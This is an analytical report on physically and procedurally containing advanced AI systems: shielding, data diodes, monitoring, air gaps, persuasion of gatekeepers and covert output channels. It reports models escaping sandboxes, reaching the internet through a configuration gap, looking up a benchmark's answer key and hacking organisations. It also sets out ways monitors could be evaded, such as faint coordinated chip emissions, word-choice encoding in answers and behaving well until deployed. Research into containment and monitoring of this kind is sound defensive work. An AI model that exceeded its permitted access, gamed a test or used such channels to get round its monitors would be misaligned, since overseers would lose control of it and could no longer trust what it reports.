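A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. In the usual optical version, the sending side has a light source and no detector, while the receiving side has a detector and no light source. No software on either computer can reverse the link, because the necessary hardware is missing. The receiver cannot signal that data was lost, so the sender adds redundancy or repeats the message.

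A data diode that points inwards lets questions and updates reach the AI without giving it a way out along the same fibre. An inference centre also has to send answers, so it needs a second link that points outwards, and together the two links still allow two-way communication. Each link only has to carry data in one direction, which is simple enough for engineers to check. Diodes work well with shielding because glass fibre brings no metal wire through the wall, but they don't stop signals that leave by radio or along the power cable.

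RAND's summary of the design does not mention emanations, but a facility meant to meet Level 5 should include the side-channel measures that the level required in 2024. RAND called Level 5 unachievable then, and two years later it says that engineers can build such centres with proven technology. Restrictions on the centres explain much of the difference. The centres would have fixed software, limited connectivity and little physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The same restrictions would make a centre easier to shield. A small group of racks can run a model without exchanging data with thousands of others, so few fibres need to cross the metal, and staff would seldom need to open the door.

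In NIST's draft SP 800-239 (July 2026), Guo and Tomlinson do not discuss emanations, TEMPEST or shielding. They limit the draft to the computing environment and leave the building, power and cooling to a separate effort. They discuss side-channel attacks only between customers who share the same computers. They note that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves through their gateways, which is a milder version of the SL5 cap.

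The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train advanced models. It finds that current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. But none of the near-term recommendations in its executive summary concerns shielding. They start with more basic work, such as securing the networks that manage the hardware and protecting the copies of a model saved during training.

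European and British rules are similar. APCTech's *Electromagnetic security*, an industry paper that argues for shielding, lists ISO 27001, the EU's NIS2 directive and guidance from two British security agencies. By its account, none sets a specific shielding requirement, and most leave the decision to the operator's risk assessment. A company can therefore satisfy all these rules with an ordinary building, even though concrete without steel reinforcement weakens radio signals by only about 5 dB above 300 MHz and hardly at all below that.

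### Is shielding worth its cost?

Bastille, a company that makes and sells radio-monitoring equipment, argues that "wrapping a data center in foil" is impractical because seals degrade and utilities have to pass through the wall. In the summary of one of its webinars, the panel concludes that Faraday cages cost too much and tend to fail over time. The panel recommends that operators watch for unauthorised radio signals instead.

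The technical complaint is sound, but it is a reason to test and maintain a shield or make it smaller. An operator can also keep using a worn shield if it still provides 50 dB of attenuation.

The cost is harder to judge. Jaikaran and Benson also say that hardening devices and the rooms around them is expensive, but give no figure. MIRI estimates 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, but for a lighter design that relies partly on jamming. A rough calculation suggests that even a heavier design could cost little compared with the racks. At MIRI's price of $32 million for eight racks, 1,000 racks cost $4 billion. If a welded shield with its doors, vents and filters cost as much as $10,000 per square metre, enclosing the 7,400-square-metre hall would cost $74 million, a little under 2% of the price of the racks.

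Delay could cost about as much. If the racks lose their value evenly over five years, each idle month costs $67 million. A shield planned from the start might add little delay, but one that fails its test after the racks arrive could hold up the whole site, which is why the SL5 Task Force wants companies to plan early. Slower repairs and lost flexibility would add costs every year, and they are probably a better argument against shielding than the price of steel.

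Whether shielding is worth the cost depends on the threat. Jaikaran and Benson note that ordinary cyberattacks work so well that spies seldom need to collect emissions. They add that data centres already have some protection because they keep outsiders at a distance and run many machines at once, which makes any single machine harder to pick out.

AI chips do leak useful information, though. Nanowerk (2026) reports that researchers in South Korea, Singapore and China used the emissions of graphics processors to work out the structure of AI models from up to six metres away, even through walls. They identified the models' layers with up to 97.6% accuracy on five types of processor. This is a lesser threat to a company that wants to protect its weights, because a model's structure contains far less information than its weights. An engineer could memorise the structure, according to RAND's 2024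 report. For containment, the experiment matters more as evidence that a chip's emissions depend on what the chip computes, because sending a deliberate signal would require the same dependence.

Running many machines at once may also fail to protect against an AI that controls them. If software made 10,000 chips radiate the same pattern, their combined power would be 10,000 times that of one chip. For a receiver far enough away to pick up all the chips about equally, that 40 dB gain would offset 40 dB of a 100 dB shield. A large data centre may therefore need better shielding than a single computer, or rules that prevent one program from controlling so many chips.

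### What monitoring can and cannot replace

Radio monitoring is good at finding ordinary transmitters. Bastille's summary describes a small computer with a 4G modem hidden in a bank's network cabinet, where it provided remote access. A sensor that recognises mobile-phone signals has a good chance of detecting such a device. The sensor would also detect a technician's forgotten phone, which a shield around the whole building would not reveal.

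A faint signal in an unfamiliar format is much harder to find. A receiver that has the code can add up N samples to gain a factor of N over the noise. A monitor without the code can only look for a little extra power, and gains about √N. Over a million samples, the receiver gains 60 dB and the monitor 30 dB, so if the signal is 40 dB below the noise at both, the receiver can read it but the monitor can't detect it.

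Operators can partly make up for this by putting sensors close to the racks. A sensor thirty times closer than the receiver gets a signal about 30 dB stronger, although the machines' ordinary emissions are stronger there too. But monitoring does not weaken a signal, so a short message could still get out before anyone reacts to an alarm.

Monitoring works better inside a shield. In an unshielded building, the sensors also pick up phones, Wi-Fi networks and broadcasts from the neighbourhood, which makes it harder to identify signals that don't belong there. A good shield makes those outside signals too weak to matter, so almost everything the sensors detect comes from the equipment in the room. However, an AI could use sensitive receivers among the racks to send messages out if they were connected to an outside network, so their data should stay inside the shield or leave only as a simple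 alarm.

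## Do people and permitted connections defeat the shield?

A shield blocks only unintended paths. A computer in a room with 100 dB of shielding can still send out anything the network allows if a network cable runs through the wall. An air-gapped computer has no such cable, but people still bring it data and hardware and take its answers away. The shield blocks neither route, so the defender has to rely on network rules, working procedures and staff judgement.

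### Shielded but networked

A fast optical link in an AI data centre can carry 400 gigabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte of model weights in 20 seconds. A radio leak of 1 kilobit per second would take about 250 years to carry the same data, so sealing the leak makes no practical difference to a thief who can use the link.

Operators control permitted connections with firewalls and similar software, which let only some traffic through. People write the rules and sometimes get them wrong, so a shielded system with a network connection is only as contained as its network rules make it. The shield starts to matter when those rules are so strict that radio becomes the easier way out, as it might under the output cap in the SL5 draft.

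### How a model got online at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a failure of this kind in September 2026 and describes its response in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises that statement, reports that OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the article.

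According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model's training task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored, offline copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It then guessed that the question came from a public test of search ability, found a copy of that test in the stored web and looked in it for the answer. It also found a gap in the filtering of a basic network service and used it to reach a public chatbot.

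Shielding would not have stopped the model's requests, which went out through the company's own network, but an air gap would have. No published account of the incident mentions a radio signal.

In its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The first assumption was false. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. An unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could have carried 1.1 terabytes in that time, though this model's access was much more limited.

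OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a model does reach the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output from the most capable models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, so a failure in the shutdown system should no longer let them keep working. In 35 seconds, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can still carry about 4.4 gigabytes, which is too little for the weights of a large model but enough for many passwords and keys.

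These barriers appear to consist mainly of software and network rules, not a true air gap. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company's red-teaming models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), discovered new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026). EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments cannot be breached.

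The September case was one of many. KSL reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot adds that its rival Anthropic admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. None of these accounts describes an AI signalling by radio, magnetism or sound. That is only weak evidence that an AI couldn't do so, because an agent with a network connection has no reason to try anything harder. The accounts are much stronger evidence that network connections should be secured first.

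OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that such documents are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Shielding is easier to document rigorously than network rules, because an engineer can measure a wall's attenuation but nobody can measure how many mistakes remain in a set of rules.

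### What crosses an air gap

Disconnecting the network closes the route that OpenAI's model used, but a working computer still needs training data, software updates and replacement parts, and its users want results. Staff carry all of this by hand, and the amount of data can be large. Taking one 20-terabyte drive out of the room every day moves an average of 1.9 gigabits per second.

Items staff carry in can also be dangerous. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reached control computers with no internet connection at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and damaged the plant's centrifuges.

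A containment team can make these transfers much narrower. It can let drives in but never out, and destroy broken ones inside the boundary. Updates can enter through a data diode, and answers can leave as text on a screen or on paper. A printed page holds about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, so a terabyte would take more than 300 million pages, far too many for anyone to steal a large model this way. But a single page can easily hold a password or an argument addressed to the person who collects it.

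### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that the person who reads the AI's output is the weak point. When people told him that they would refuse to let an AI out, he offered to play the AI against them. He and the other player, the gatekeeper, talked by text for at least two hours, and he won if the gatekeeper agreed, within the game, to release him. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or make real threats.

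He won the first two games, in 2002. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games, winning one and losing two. He stopped after that and wrote in 2008 that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Three wins in five games are weak evidence of how often such persuasion works. If the odds were the same in all five games, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were volunteers from a small community that already took AI risk seriously. They also knew that nothing would really escape, so they risked losing at most some money and pride by giving in. Yudkowsky has never published the conversations, so nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. A player might, for instance, give in to help convince the public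 that AI is dangerous.

In the games, some gatekeepers who felt certain they would refuse gave in, even though they faced only a human typing, so feeling certain doesn't guarantee that a person will refuse. But two of the people with the most money at stake held out, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a clever enough talker always wins.

### Evidence from larger experiments

Evidence on AI persuasion is now much better. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

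The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. The AI still won in a follow-up where the researchers gave the experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments.

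The advantage seems to come from how quickly an AI can produce relevant information. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human response speeds and message lengths, the coached experts could match it. A containment team could impose the same limit. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces roughly one token per second, or about 15 bits per second. A cap of 25 kb/s would make stealing a compressed model take a year, but it is about 1,700 times higher than that typing rate, so it would do almost nothing to slow the AI's arguments.

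Changing people's minds on an issue is easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. A guard can expect manipulation, knows the answer the job requires and would face consequences for giving in. But the experiments measured conversations, while an AI in a box might talk to the same guard for months. They also tested existing systems, and a superintelligence would presumably do better. The results make it unreasonable to assume that a well-trained person can out-argue the machine, but they don't measure how often a guard would fail.

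Guards can also fail without anyone persuading them. A month before the September incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule that staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In September, the run continued for about five times that long after a person had acknowledged the alert, perhaps because the staff assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked.

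### Requiring several people to agree

In the RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater respond to the persuasion problem by arguing that persuasion is uncertain, because an AI cannot know in advance that an argument will work on a particular person. If several people have to approve a dangerous step, such as connecting a cable, the AI has to persuade all of them, and each additional person makes failure more likely.

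The benefit of requiring several gatekeepers to agree depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that it persuades all n is 0.3^n.

Now suppose that one time in five the AI hits on an argument that works on nearly everyone, with a 90% chance of persuading each person, and that otherwise its chance with each is 15%. A single gatekeeper still gives in 30% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. But the chance that all of them agree is now

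0.2 × 0.9^n + 0.8 × 0.15^n

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| Gatekeepers who must agree | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 7% |

Ten gatekeepers who respond to the same arguments protect only slightly better than two who judge independently. Adding more people soon stops helping much, and choosing people who are likely to disagree helps more.

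Colleagues who share a manager, a deadline and a training course tend to make the same mistakes, and they may also defer to whoever signs first. A defender can reduce both problems by choosing gatekeepers from different organisations and collecting their votes separately. It may also help if only one gatekeeper reads the AI's messages and the others compare a short written request with fixed criteria. The votes would still not be fully independent, because a reader persuaded by the AI becomes an advocate for its proposal.

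Repeated attempts weaken the protection. With three independent gatekeepers, an AI that tried every week would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within six months. Shutting the AI down after its first improper request would limit it to one attempt, with a 2.7% chance of success. To make that attempt, it would also have to reveal its intentions to several people, any of whom could report it.

The rule blocks some legitimate work. If each gatekeeper wrongly refuses 5% of reasonable requests, three gatekeepers together block about 14% and ten block about 40%. Staff whose reasonable requests are often refused will press for exceptions, so the rule is easier to maintain for rare decisions, such as opening the room during a run, than for every answer the AI gives.

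### Work that needs no live connection

Much useful work requires no live connection, which weakens the objection that a fully isolated AI would be useless. For example, OpenAI has resumed frontier training without a live connection. The table gives some examples of such work.

| Work | Live connection | How people can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on stored data | not needed | tests of the trained model, which it may try to game |
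| Proving theorems | not needed | a small proof-checking program |
| Analysing stored research papers | not needed, though the copy goes out of date | comparison with the papers |
| Writing software | rarely needed | code review, tests, proofs of particular properties |
| Designing drugs or machines | not needed, but people outside must run the experiments | building and testing the design, at some risk |
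| Answering customers, handling email, trading | essential | little chance to check before the effect |

The bottom row includes much of what companies pay for, and isolation slows the work in the other rows. An online agent that needs a new data set can download it in seconds, but an isolated one must wait for someone to approve the request, inspect the data and carry it in. If each exchange takes a day, a project that needs 200 of them takes most of a year.

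OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many of the paused jobs could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure environments. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. For a site with 1,000 racks worth $4 billion, all running monitored models, that would tie up the equivalent of $800 million in hardware. The rough estimate for a welded shield around such a site was $74 million. If AI companies are already willing to spend that much on monitoring, lost connectivity probably deters them from shielding more than the price of the metal does.

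### What the answers can carry

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to permitted output matters most where answers are hard to check. Proofs are the easiest to check, and software is much harder. At the 1,500 tokens per second that a 25 kb/s cap allows, an AI could send 100,000 lines of code in about 11 minutes, assuming ten tokens per line. A person who reviews 400 lines an hour would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and would still miss some flaws. Reading the source code may not be enough, because a compiler (the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run) can insert a back door that does not appear in the source, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984.

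If someone installs harmful code written by the isolated AI on a networked computer, that code can communicate freely. Defenders can test it first in a second isolated room, but code that waits for a particular date or an internet connection may behave normally there. It is safer to ask the AI for small programs with precise specifications and to require a proof that each program meets its specification. This restricts what the AI can usefully write, and the proof covers only what the specification mentions.

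Advice is even harder to check, because a business plan or safety recommendation can be accurate in every sentence and still steer the reader towards a decision that benefits the AI. People could compare the advice with that of other systems, but systems with similar training may share the same bias.

Even a correct and harmless answer can contain a hidden message for someone who knows how to read it. If a 300-word answer has 30 places where either of two words would do, the choices can encode 30 bits, enough to pick one of a billion prearranged messages. A proof can hide a message in the same way, because most theorems have many valid proofs. A separate program that rewords every answer would scramble most of these choices. The strictest option is to release only whether a proof exists, which limits each answer to one bit but withholds the reasoning that mathematicians would want to read.

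Isolation also ends when the company puts the model to use. EconoTimes reports that once a new OpenAI model has passed its safety tests, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, and a public release may follow after more tests. If an AI behaved well in isolation only because it expected this access, it would get online without sending a signal through the shield.
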